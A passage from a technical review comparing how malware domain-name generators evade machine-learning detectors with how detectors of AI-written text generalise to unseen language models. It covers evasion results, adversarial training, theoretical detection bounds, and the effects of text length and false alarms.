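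Peck and colleagues go further and speculate that any detector relying on the name alone has this weakness inherently. Their data support only part of this. After training on CharBot's names, their LSTM caught 81% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, so r − f was 0.80 and the names evidently still contained a good deal of evidence. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the practical limit, it caught only 55%.

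The limit of one false positive per thousand legitimate names helps the attacker because a tuned generator needs to imitate only one common kind of legitimate name. The detector can then catch the generated names only by also flagging legitimate names of that kind, and the limit allows very few such errors.

### Training on tuned names

Adversarial training adds tuned names to the training data, labelled as generated. It is the most common defence, appearing in 21 of the 32 studies in the review. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez conclude that it fixes the known weakness but does little else. Their main example is a 2021 study by Zheng and colleagues. According to the review, adversarial training in that study raised detection of known tuned generators from 63% to 92%, while detection of unseen ones stayed at about 56%. The review gives no false-positive rate for these figures.

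The CharBot paper has the most informative test of this, because Peck and colleagues trained the LSTM on domains from each of three tuned generators in turn and tested it on all three each time. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Added to the training data | CharBot | DeepDGA | Spooren's generator | Ordinary families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6% | 34.0% | 4.0% | 96.8% |
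| CharBot names | 55.2% | 92.5% | 19.7% | 95.5% |
| DeepDGA names | 12.4% | 98.4% | 7.3% | 96.7% |
| Names from Spooren's generator | 23.6% | 88.7% | 40.3% | 95.2% |

(For the detector trained on DeepDGA names, the paper prints the same three figures for tuned names at a false-positive rate of 1%, so one set is probably a copying error.)

These results show that adversarial training can help against other attacks. Training on CharBot's names raised recall on DeepDGA from 34% to 92.5%, although the two generators work in completely different ways. Training on DeepDGA's names helped very little against CharBot. Training on the names that were hardest to detect seems to have improved the detector the most, perhaps because it had to learn finer distinctions to catch them. Adversarial training lowered recall on ordinary families by at most 1.6 percentage points.

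Even with the best of these detection rates, a network would remain exposed. The LSTM still missed 45% of CharBot's names after training on 100,000 of them, and 60% of those from Spooren's generator. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, such training raised B-RF's recall on CharBot only from 1.7% to 1.8%. The LSTM's 55% recall on CharBot may also overstate its performance. CharBot made the training and test names from the same 10,000 popular sites, so the LSTM had probably trained on about ten other alterations of each original.

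The review cites this paper for the claim that evasion remained at 77.74% after training, and elsewhere gives 79.80%. The first figure matches only the result for FANCI at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate the LSTM missed 19% and B-RF 36%, but the review does not report that the outcome depended so heavily on the detector. The second figure is not in the version of the paper that Peck and colleagues posted publicly.

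Sidi and colleagues found less transfer. Training the four networks on 2,000 of MaskDGA's names raised their average F1 score on that attack from 0.495 to 0.88, but lowered it from about 0.78 to 0.67 on DeepDGA's names and from 0.98 to 0.94 on unaltered names. Training on DeepDGA's names did not improve detection of MaskDGA's names, but this part of the experiment is hard to interpret because they labelled DeepDGA's names as legitimate. They also tried distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels, but it made almost no difference.

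The tuned names in these tests stayed the same after the detector improved, but a real attacker could respond. In their review, Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez describe a 2025 generator, by Pregardier and colleagues, that learns from its own successes and continued to evade detectors after adversarial training. Detectors can also learn continually, and in a 2023 study by Ren and colleagues, one that did so had an F1 score of 0.75 on a succession of new generators, compared with 0.67 for ordinary models. But the review also reports that the method lowered the F1 score on unaltered data from 0.93 to 0.75, which would be a serious drawback for most networks.

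### Whether tuned names help with ordinary new families

Anderson and colleagues used adversarial training for a different purpose, to test whether DeepDGA's names could help a detector recognise ordinary malware families it had never seen. They withheld each of ten families in turn, trained a random forest on the other nine with and without 10,000 DeepDGA names, and measured recall on the withheld family at a false-positive rate of 1%.

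| Withheld family, hardest first | Without DeepDGA names | With DeepDGA names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramdo | 0.54 | 0.54 | none |
| Pykspa | 0.67 | 0.71 | +0.04 |
| Kraken | 0.72 | 0.76 | +0.04 |
| Simda | 0.75 | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| Cryptolocker | 0.87 | 0.88 | +0.01 |
| Locky | 0.87 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Ramnit | 0.94 | 0.94 | none |
| Qakbot | 0.94 | 0.94 | none |
| Dircrypt | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
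| Corebot | 0.97 | 0.97 | none |

Recall rose for four families, stayed the same for four and fell for two. The paper reports averages of 0.68 and 0.70, but its rows average 0.82 and 0.83. The overall gain is less than one percentage point, too small to support a general claim. However, three of the four hardest families improved by four points each. With 10,000 names per family, the choice of test names is unlikely to explain this, but chance variation in training could, since Anderson and colleagues report only one result for each case.

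This small gain is compatible with Zheng's failure to detect unseen tuned generators. Simda, Kraken and Pykspa produce almost pronounceable names. DeepDGA does too, so its names could supply examples that the training data lacked. A generator designed to look legitimate in some other way would produce names unlike those examples. In both cases, as with ordinary families, the detector improved on names that resembled its training data.

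### Training on failed lookups

Drichel and colleagues (2020) suggested that CharBot evades detection partly because most researchers train detectors on names that resolve to an address, such as those of popular sites. They trained theirs on failed lookups instead, and reported that these detectors correctly classified names from both CharBot and Spooren's generator.

The idea is plausible. A network trained on popular sites learns to classify names that resemble them as safe. In failed lookups, the legitimate names come largely from typing errors and faulty software, so resemblance to a popular site is weaker evidence that a name is safe. But mistyping a famous address produces almost exactly the kind of name CharBot generates, so a detector that catches CharBot's names by their form will probably also flag some typing errors.

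Drichel and Meyer later found shortcuts in the residual network used in that study, including the number of dots in a name. CharBot's names have a single dot, far fewer than the average legitimate lookup, so the network may have recognised their format rather than the way they were generated. Those detections are still useful to a defender, but the network might lose its resistance to the attacks if the shortcuts were removed. Running the attacks on a version without the shortcuts would test this.

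Peck and colleagues considered the more direct remedy of flagging any name that differs from a popular one by a character or two. They doubted that this was practical because they estimated that CharBot could produce about 1.8 billion names from its list. However, a compact index of those names would fit in a few gigabytes. The stronger objections are that the index would protect only against alterations of the names it covers, and that real typing errors would constantly trigger it.

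### Evidence beyond the name

Peck's and Sidi's groups both concluded that detectors should use more than the domain name. An attacker can choose the name freely but has less control over how long ago it was registered, which addresses it resolves to and which machines look it up. Curtin and colleagues had mixed results with registration records and tested only ordinary malware.

In *Hardening Inline DGA Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, Sivaguru (2019) tested detectors on domain names tuned to evade classifiers. The detectors used context from the DNS query and its reply, which is available immediately, and did not need registration databases or past traffic. Sivaguru concluded that they were more accurate and more robust to attack than detectors that used only the name.

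Detectors described as "more robust" may still not be robust enough. A 2020 paper by Sivaguru and colleagues pursued the same idea, but according to Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, its detector missed 79.94% of CharBot's names at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it caught about 20%. The name-only LSTM of Peck and colleagues caught 15% when trained on real traffic and 6% when trained on popular sites. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate and used different data, but it suggests that adding a few facts from a single query and reply improves detection only modestly over using the name alone.

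Attackers can also manipulate the context a detector uses. Some recent systems represent domains, addresses and machines as a network and look for suspicious patterns in the connections. The review describes a 2024 attack by Nazzal and colleagues that evaded such a system 80% of the time by changing the connections but not the names. Creating false connections takes more effort than choosing different letters, so using context makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

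The most helpful context against a conventional DGA should be the number of suspicious names that one machine looks up. A machine infected with Conficker's variant C tried 500 names a day. If CharBot had generated those names, the LSTM that caught only 5.6% of CharBot's names would still have flagged about 28 a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a healthy machine that looked up 500 different names a day would cause a false alarm about every second day. A detector that misses most individual names could therefore still identify the infected machine quite easily.

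This calculation wrongly assumes that errors are spread evenly. Chrome's random lookups, for example, would produce bursts of false alarms on healthy machines. The advantage also disappears if the operator registers every name. None of the four experiments measured detection per machine, so they do not show whether the generators could hide an infection from a defender who counts each machine's alarms.

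After removing the shortcuts from their classifier, Drichel and Meyer also designed a system that uses context and avoids those biases. They report that it matched the detection rate of the leading name-only classifiers. They measured that rate on names from real malware, so it does not establish how well the system would detect names tuned to evade it. The result does suggest that context can make up for much of the recall that a stricter classifier loses.

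### Simulated attackers and old targets

Researchers played the attacker in all of this work, since there is no documented case of a botnet operator using a generator tuned against a machine-learning classifier. The results could be too pessimistic because researchers can ignore constraints that would stop an operator, as MaskDGA's underscores illustrate. Only a quarter of the 32 studies in the review measured how often generated names were already registered. The results could also be too optimistic, because researchers tend to stop once they have shown an effect, whereas an operator could keep revising a generator for as long as that was profitable.

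The targeted detectors are old. The review lists FANCI, from 2018, and the original LSTM, from 2016, among the targets of studies published in 2025. How well a newer detector such as DRIFT would perform against these generators is unknown. It might well find evidence that the older ones missed, as the LSTM did where the forest failed. It would still be subject to the limit on performance that applies to every name-only detector, and nobody has measured how far a well-tuned generator can lower that limit.

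Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez rated only 4 of the 32 studies, including MaskDGA, highly reproducible, meaning that the code, data and settings are public. They rated DeepDGA and Spooren's study medium and CharBot low. None of the 32 papers reported the random seeds needed to repeat a training run exactly. Some researchers withhold code deliberately, because publishing a good generator would also help criminals. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez propose sharing the generated names while restricting the code.

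Private sharing has made up for part of this. Spooren and colleagues gave Peck's group 150,000 names from their generator, and the names were just as effective against detectors that other people had trained on other data, which makes this one of the better-supported results in the field. The results for DeepDGA are less well supported, even though its creators shared the code. The names in the original paper are 5 to 12 letters long, while those that Peck and colleagues produced were considerably longer on average than popular names. When Sidi and colleagues ran the generator, it kept producing the same few names until they changed how it trained. The two groups also disagree about whether an operator could use the names. Sidi and colleagues called them impractical because short, readable names are often already registered, and gave the example of laner.com, which belonged to an electrical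 supplier. Peck and colleagues found that 499 of their 500 names were available. The DeepDGA figures in the three papers therefore describe three different sets of names, and a defence that works on one set may not work on the others.

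## How detecting text differs from detecting domain names

The domain-name results can predict how text detectors will behave only if the two problems share the features that produced those results. A detector that uses only the domain name has perhaps a dozen characters to work with. The algorithms it must detect are mostly unrelated, and their designers could choose almost any string. Analysts can establish exactly which names an algorithm produces, and a single false alarm rarely does serious harm. Text differs on all these points, and some of the differences make detection easier while others make it harder.

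### The limit on any detector

The total variation distance (TV), which limits every name-only detector, limits text detectors in the same way. Let P(x) be the probability that a human writer produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a language model does. TV is half the sum of the differences over all possible texts:

TV = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the limit to a detector that uses the exact distributions of human and machine text. If the two kinds of text are equally common and the total variation distance between their distributions is 0.2, even this detector misclassifies 40% of texts.

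Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the same limit into a bound on AUROC by calculating the area under the best ROC curve in which recall exceeds the false-positive rate by at most TV:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. A recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

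The bound is a theorem, but it doesn't determine how large TV is for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as language models improve, and their evidence for this is thin. In one experiment, larger networks came closer to matching an artificial source of three-token sequences (a token is a word or part of a word). In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with human text. They could not calculate the true TV, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The larger models came closer to human text by this measure, but the grouping hides most of the differences between texts, so the true TV may not have shrunk.

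A model could write faultless prose and still be easy to recognise if it wrote the same prose too often, because the total variation distance between its text and human text would remain large. Recent tests differ on whether newer models' text is harder to detect. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found the newest models' text hardest to classify, while *LLMTrace* (2025) found newer models' text slightly easier, probably because its detectors had trained on more text like it.

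### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection can be possible even when the total variation distance (TV) between single human and machine sentences is small, because evidence accumulates across sentences. Suppose a feature, such as a turn of phrase, appears in 40% of human sentences and 60% of machine sentences. If a detector sees one sentence and uses only this feature, its best rule is to flag the sentence when the feature is present, and it will be wrong 40% of the time.

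In 100 independent sentences, the feature appears about 40 times if a person wrote them and about 60 times if a machine did, with a standard deviation of about 5 in each case. A detector that flags any text with 50 or more occurrences will wrongly flag 2.7% of human texts and miss 1.7% of machine texts. The total variation distance between human and machine writing is 0.2 for one sentence but about 0.96 for the whole text. Even with a stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1% of human texts, the detector would catch about 82% of machine texts.

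The two papers are therefore compatible, as Schnell also points out. Sadasivan's bound holds at any length, but it uses the total variation distance (TV) between whole texts, which can grow with length. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of sentences needed grows as 1/TV², where TV is now the distance for a single sentence. If models improved until the feature appeared in 45% of human sentences and 55% of machine sentences, the same accuracy would take about 400 sentences.

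The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent, but sentences in one essay share a subject and a style. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, allow for this by reducing the effective length. With the fairly mild dependence they simulated, 100 tokens were worth about 54 independent ones. Reducing the 100 sentences by the same proportion would raise both error rates to about 7%. But *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that, even with dependence, both kinds of error can fall exponentially with length, at least for a detector built to recognise one particular model.

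A more troublesome assumption is that the human rate of 40% applies to the person who wrote the text. If a writer habitually uses the feature in 60% of sentences, a longer text makes a mistake more likely. A detector would wrongly flag a single sentence by that writer 60% of the time and a text of 100 sentences 98% of the time.

Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist working in a second language write very differently. Defenders can measure machine-generated text by querying the models, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes, but they cannot sample every possible writer. This limitation harms people whose writing happens to resemble a machine's, without favouring either the detector or the evader.

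### What length does in practice

Janga and Zhan measured how text length affects Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a passage is to two language models. They cut human and machine texts to between 10 and 200 tokens and set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate.

| Length in tokens | Recall, threshold set for that length | False-positive rate, threshold set for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
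| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

The right-hand column shows the results of using one threshold for passages of every length. A short passage gives a noisier average score, so more human passages cross a threshold set for long ones. The size and even the direction of this effect depend on the detector. For one that measures the probability of the words under GPT-2, the false-positive rate at 10 tokens fell to 1%, because short passages score lower on average.

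Defenders can correct this by setting a separate threshold for each passage length. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, doing so cut false positives on 50-word passages from 5.6% to 1.5%, and the detector still caught 79% of machine-written excerpts. But short passages contain less evidence, and no threshold can change that. Janga and Zhan's formula implies that the GPT-2 detector would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80% recall at a 5% false-positive rate, although they tested nothing longer than 200 tokens.

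Training a detector for short passages helps considerably. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compares three detectors trained on scientific text, separately for each passage length. Their AUROCs were between 0.84 and 0.87 at 25 characters, about the length of a long domain name, and at least 0.997 at 400 characters.

Woodbridge and colleagues' LSTM reached an AUC of 0.9993 on domain names, most of them no longer than 25 characters. This result comes from a favourable test, but it shows that shortness alone doesn't make a string hard to classify. A random-looking name differs from a real one at almost every character, while 25 characters of a model's prose are ordinary English. Machine-generated text is more like the names from word-list DGAs, on which detectors did worst, but it is usually much longer. The extra length helps detectors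 with essays and articles, but not with short answers or brief posts.

### Many lookups from one machine

In DNS traffic, the counterpart of a longer text is a longer series of lookups from one machine. Krishnan, Taylor and colleagues, in *Crossing the Threshold*, built a detector that judges a machine by such a series, and tested it on university traffic recorded in March 2012. It scores each machine on its failed lookups and ignores the letters in the names. A failed lookup for a domain that the machine has not tried before raises the score, and a repeated failure lowers it. The detector flags the machine once the series is 99 times as likely to come from an infected machine as from a healthy one.

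If each new failure were four times as likely on an infected machine as on a clean one, four in a row would be enough, since together they would be 4⁴, or 256, times as likely. In tests, the detector needed three or four failures on average and never more than nine. It caught 94% of infected machines at a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Tuning a generator to produce ordinary-looking names would not help it evade this detector as long as most of its lookups failed.

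A series of names can also contain evidence that no single name does. The Pizd family joins two words from a list of 384, so each of its names may look harmless. *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms* treats repeated words as a version of the birthday problem, in which two people in a small group are surprisingly likely to share a birthday. If Pizd picks its words at random, a set of 12 names has a roughly even chance of repeating a word, and a set of 30 has a 99% chance.

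A detector can also combine many posts from one social media account. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) develops a test that updates its evidence with each new text from a source. Chakraborty and colleagues found that giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed a bell curve, doubling the evidence would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so training on pairs may have improved the classifier in some other way.

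An infected machine keeps looking up domain names until it finds its server, so a detector can gather more evidence over time, whereas a teacher checking a single essay has only the finished text. Schnell contrasts judging a finished essay with Turing's imitation game, in which the interrogator can always ask another question.

### How much the generators have in common

Domain-name detectors missed some new malware families completely because different programmers had written unrelated algorithms. Language models learn from much the same human text by similar methods, so a new model should resemble its predecessors more closely than a new malware family does. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) supports this with its finding that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests.

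Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this similarity means. Two answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded the original study's main similarity threshold. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

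Neither group collected human answers to the same requests, and people might also choose a river. The comparison with people matters most for detection, because similarity between models helps a detector only if the models resemble each other more than they resemble people.

Models also have traits of their own. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies with high accuracy which model wrote a text. A text detector could therefore learn the traits of particular models instead of the traits that models share, much as the LSTM learned Beebone's patterns only when Beebone was in its training data.

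Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen text, can also make a familiar model's output harder to recognise. In *PhantomHunter* (2025), existing detectors recognised a Llama 2 model's output less accurately as the number of scientific abstracts it had trained on increased, and one detector's accuracy fell by 41%. The fine-tuned models still shared statistical traits with the original model, which a detector could learn to use. On balance, common origins help the text detector, though less so against privately modified models.

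### What the output has to achieve

A botnet's domain name doesn't have to mean anything, but the malware and the operator must both be able to compute it. Defenders who have the code and the seed can therefore list the names in advance. In 2019, the authorities acting against Avalanche dealt with almost 2 million names that its malware would generate over the next five years, according to *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*.

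Text has no equivalent of the shared list of domain names, because someone who asks a model for an essay doesn't need anyone else to be able to reproduce it. The model can choose its words at random, and the user can pick the best of several versions or edit one by hand. This makes detection easier to evade, unless the model's provider keeps a record of its output or adds a watermark.

A text has to make sense and serve its purpose. CharBot could change any letters in a domain name as long as the result was unregistered, but an essay altered that freely would be useless. This constraint makes detection easier, although most ideas can be expressed in very different words.

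People trying to evade detection also differ in how often they must succeed. A botnet operator needs only one domain name that works. A student who submits a machine-generated essay needs that particular essay to pass, so even a moderately good detector is a real risk. Spammers are more like botnet operators because they can succeed even if many of their messages are blocked.

### Labels and mixed authorship

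An analyst who has a DGA's code can determine whether it produces a given name, but that doesn't make the name malicious. Of 3,958 registered names that prosecutors classified in the 2017 and 2018 Avalanche operations, 2,411 were benign. One was arbres.com, which the Nymaim malware could generate, but "arbres" is also the French word for "trees".

For text, even the question of origin may have no yes-or-no answer, because a person may have a model polish their draft or may rewrite a model's draft. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) analyses texts in which only part of the content is machine-like. If that part makes up a fraction s of the text, the benefit of length is multiplied by s², so a text that is half machine-like must be four times as long as one that is entirely machine-like to provide the same evidence.

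In the earlier example, the feature would appear in 50% of the sentences in a text of mixed authorship, compared with 40% in a human one. With 100 sentences, both error rates would rise to about 16%. Mixed authorship therefore makes evasion easier. It also makes test scores harder to interpret, because researchers have to decide how much machine involvement counts as machine-written.

### What a false alarm costs

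A false alarm about a domain name usually wastes some of an analyst's time or blocks one connection. Seizing a legitimate domain is more serious, because its owner may struggle to get it back. An analyst can also check an alarm about an infected machine fairly easily by examining the machine.

With text, a false alarm can become an accusation of cheating, and the essay itself may contain nothing that could clear its author. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100. As with generated domain names, the share of flags that were correct would depend on how common machine-written essays were. To avoid false accusations, a cautious institution has to set a strict threshold, so it will miss more machine-written text. A filter that only hides suspected spam can be less strict.

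### What tests on text should find

If length and common origins matter as much as this comparison suggests, text detectors should handle unfamiliar language models better than domain-name classifiers handle unfamiliar DGAs. For unaltered passages of several hundred words, recall at a 1% false-positive rate should fall somewhat when a model is absent from the training data, but detectors should not miss nearly all the text from a mainstream model, as classifiers did with Matsnu's domain names. The advantage should shrink as passages get shorter and mostly disappear for passages of a sentence or two.

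False positives should be harder to predict than misses, because defenders can sample text from new models but not from every kind of writer. This prediction would be wrong if detectors often missed nearly all the long, unaltered text from new mainstream models, or if false-positive rates hardly varied between groups of writers.

The comparison is less useful for understanding deliberate evasion, because evaders must preserve the text's meaning, which helps the detector, but can revise the text, which helps them. It suggests only that evading a text detector should take more than changing a few characters, which was enough for CharBot to evade domain-name classifiers.

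## Text detectors facing language models they were not trained on

### How text detectors work

Most text detectors are classifiers trained on texts labelled as written by humans or by machines. The simplest rely on hand-made features, as FANCI did with domain names. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 features, including the number of paragraphs, the variety of grammatical patterns and how much a standard program can compress the text.

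Other classifiers start with an encoder, a small language model that has already learned from unlabelled text to represent a passage as a list of numbers. Developers add a final layer that turns those numbers into a score, then fine-tune the whole network on labelled texts. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared five encoders, including RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. These encoders have 66 million to 184 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), far fewer than the models whose text they are used to detect.

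The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram are also neural networks trained on human and machine text, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Pangram is trained on human texts paired with closely matching machine-written ones, which should make it harder for the network to rely on subject matter.

The second main kind of detector needs no labelled examples. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, which gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

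PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Language models tend to write likely tokens, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. When Baidya and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2 as the measuring model, the median perplexity was 44 for human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. Perplexity alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.91.

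People also write predictable text, so low perplexity is weak evidence of machine authorship. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT try to correct for this by comparing the words in a text with those a language model would likely have produced at each point.

### Tests on unseen models

Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on text collections from two competitions held in 2025. The PAN collection has about 24,000 essays, news articles and pieces of fiction, with machine text from GPT-4o (2024) and other models. The COLING collection has about 611,000 English texts from more varied sources, with machine text from GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and other models released in 2023 and 2024. They then took the best classifier trained on each collection and tested both on 2,038 texts from three models released in late 2025. One of these models, DeepSeek V3.2, has about 670 billion parameters, and the makers of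 the other two have not published their sizes.

| Unseen model | Misses, support vector machine trained on PAN | Misses, random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The random forest flags most texts, human or machine-written, which makes it seem to handle GPT-5.2 much better. In a sample of 10,000 texts from its own collection, it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, or 74%. Its F1 score on that sample works out at 0.81, but flagging every text would have scored 0.77. The test on new models contained no human texts, so its results don't show these false positives. The forest's result for Gemini is worse than it looks. It cleared 18% of Gemini's texts and only 26% of human ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

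The support vector machine's results are more informative. It had a false-positive rate of 6% on its own collection and caught nearly all the text from two of the three new models, so its trouble detecting GPT-5.2's text must come from something particular to that text, not just from the model being new.

Rehman and Islam (2026), in *DeBERTa-Sentinel*, had a far better result. They fine-tuned a small version of DeBERTa on web articles and on versions rephrased by GPT-3.5 and Llama, then tested it on versions rephrased by Claude. It caught all of Claude's texts and wrongly flagged 3.07% of the human ones. The language models that did the rephrasing were old, and the paper contrasts them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which came out in 2024. The sizes of GPT-3.5 and Claude are unpublished.

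This was an easy kind of generalisation, because all three models followed the same instruction to rephrase the same kind of article. In the ordinary test, after training on all three models, the detector missed 0.67% of texts, so the unseen model was if anything easier to detect. The data may also have contained a shortcut. The human articles came from a cleaned collection, without surplus line breaks or special characters such as curly quotation marks, while Llama's and Claude's texts kept nearly all their original formatting. A network could learn from Llama's texts that leftover formatting indicates a machine, and then use it to detect Claude's. Cleaning both kinds of text in the same way and repeating the test would show how much the formatting mattered.

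Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on about 37,000 length-matched texts from HC3, a collection that pairs human answers to questions with answers from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They then tested the encoders on answers from five models whose output was not in the training data: TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Llama 2 (13 billion), all from 2023 or 2024. On questions from HC3, RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 for every model.

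Some of these AUROCs allow good detection at a tolerable false-positive rate. With its threshold set to catch 95% of Llama 3.1's answers, RoBERTa flagged 3% of human answers. BERT, an older encoder trained on the same data, flagged 33.5% of human answers when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the smaller Qwen model's answers, although its AUROC was still 0.917.

Two other trained detectors, DeTeCtive and SeqXGPT, did much worse on newer models. In *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026), both were less than 62% accurate on unseen text from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which date from 2025 and 2026 and whose sizes are unpublished. The same paper introduces a detector that measures how much the transitions between sentences vary. It did better on models whose transitions varied in the way it was trained to detect, but failed on GPT-5, whose transitions were unusually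 uniform. Adding GPT-5's text to the training data only partly solved the problem.

A detector's success on one new language model is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed on the next. Malware domain-name classifiers had the same problem with new malware families, and it persists in text detection, at least for small classifiers, even though language models have shared origins.

### New model or new kind of text

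In practice, a detector that meets a new model often meets new subjects, genres and writers at the same time. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, separated these changes. They collected 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven open models from 2024 and 2025, with 14 to 123 billion parameters, wrote a counterpart to every text under six kinds of prompt. Xia and colleagues removed bullet points, stock phrases such as "Certainly!" and other obvious signs of machine writing.

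One study fine-tuned a separate detector for each combination of source, model and prompt, using two encoders, and then changed the source, model or prompt while keeping the other two fixed. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nearly perfect |
| Prompt | 80% to 89% when one of the prompts included three human examples, and little effect otherwise |
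| Model | Poor for detectors trained on Qwen or Solar and tested on Llama, and more stable otherwise |
| Source of the texts | As low as 57%, for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news |

Changing the source of the text hurt the detectors' performance most. A new source wasn't always harmful, since detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news than those trained on abstracts. Xia and colleagues suspected that the many passive verbs in abstracts were partly responsible, but after they corrected for testing 80 language features, none was significantly related to the loss in performance. These results are also a worst case, because each detector was trained on text from one model, one prompt and one source, while a developer would normally mix many.

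Pudasaini and colleagues found a similar loss between their two collections. The support vector machine's F1 score fell from 0.97 on PAN to 0.77 on COLING, about what it would have scored by flagging every text. PAN-trained classifiers relied mostly on grammatical variety, while COLING-trained ones relied on the number of paragraphs. In the COLING sample, the typical human text that the forest cleared had 17 paragraphs, and the typical one it wrongly flagged had one, like most of the machine texts. The number of paragraphs depends more on where a text came from than on who wrote it, much as the number of dots did in domain names.

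Some of this loss is avoidable. On a third collection, which contained essays, news articles and machine text from GPT-3.5 and Claude (both from about 2023), the best single classifier trained on PAN had an average F1 score of 0.64. Combining four classifiers trained on the same data raised it to 0.95. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry that took another approach. In an earlier task, features designed for particular models had worked well in training but never appeared in texts from other subject areas. The team therefore kept only general measures such as vocabulary richness, giving up some accuracy on familiar text.

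The worst failure on a new source is also the hardest to interpret. When Baidya and colleagues tested their HC3-trained detectors on ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 for the five unseen language models. But the genre was hardly new, since 69% of HC3's question-and-answer pairs come from the same forum. ELECTRA, trained on the same data, still scored between 0.91 and 0.97. DeBERTa also scored 0.88 in another test on ELI5, where the machine text came from Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. A difference in how the collections were prepared, or instability in DeBERTa's training, is a more likely explanation than the subject matter.

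DeBERTa's errors on ELI5 were nearly all false alarms. It gave human answers an average score of 0.85 on a scale where 1 means certainly machine-written, and its 57% accuracy in the Mistral test implies that it flagged about 85% of them. RoBERTa caught almost every Mistral answer but flagged about 41% of human ones at its default threshold. Its AUROC was still 0.97, so most machine answers scored above most human ones and a stricter threshold would have prevented many of the errors. The researchers would have needed human text from the new source to choose that threshold.

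*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold was set for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text. The rate was higher on web pages mostly written before language models came into wide use. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Domain-name detectors had a similar problem when researchers moved from lists of popular sites to real traffic.

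### Competitions and commercial detectors

PAN's annual Voight-Kampff competition on detecting machine-generated text began in 2024 as a successor to tasks on identifying authors, and participants from another laboratory have supplied disguised texts to try to defeat the detectors (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026). In 2025, the winning system had an F1 score of 0.989, while Binoculars, using Llama 3.1 (2024) as its language model, scored 0.866. In *Unibuc*, Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2026) reported about 0.994 in their own experiments for that year's competition.

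The competition shows that training on labelled text helps when the test resembles the training data, but its scores are a poor guide to performance on later models. The support vector machine that missed 23.3% of GPT-5.2's texts scored 0.973 on PAN, higher than every system on Pudasaini's version of the leaderboard except the winner.

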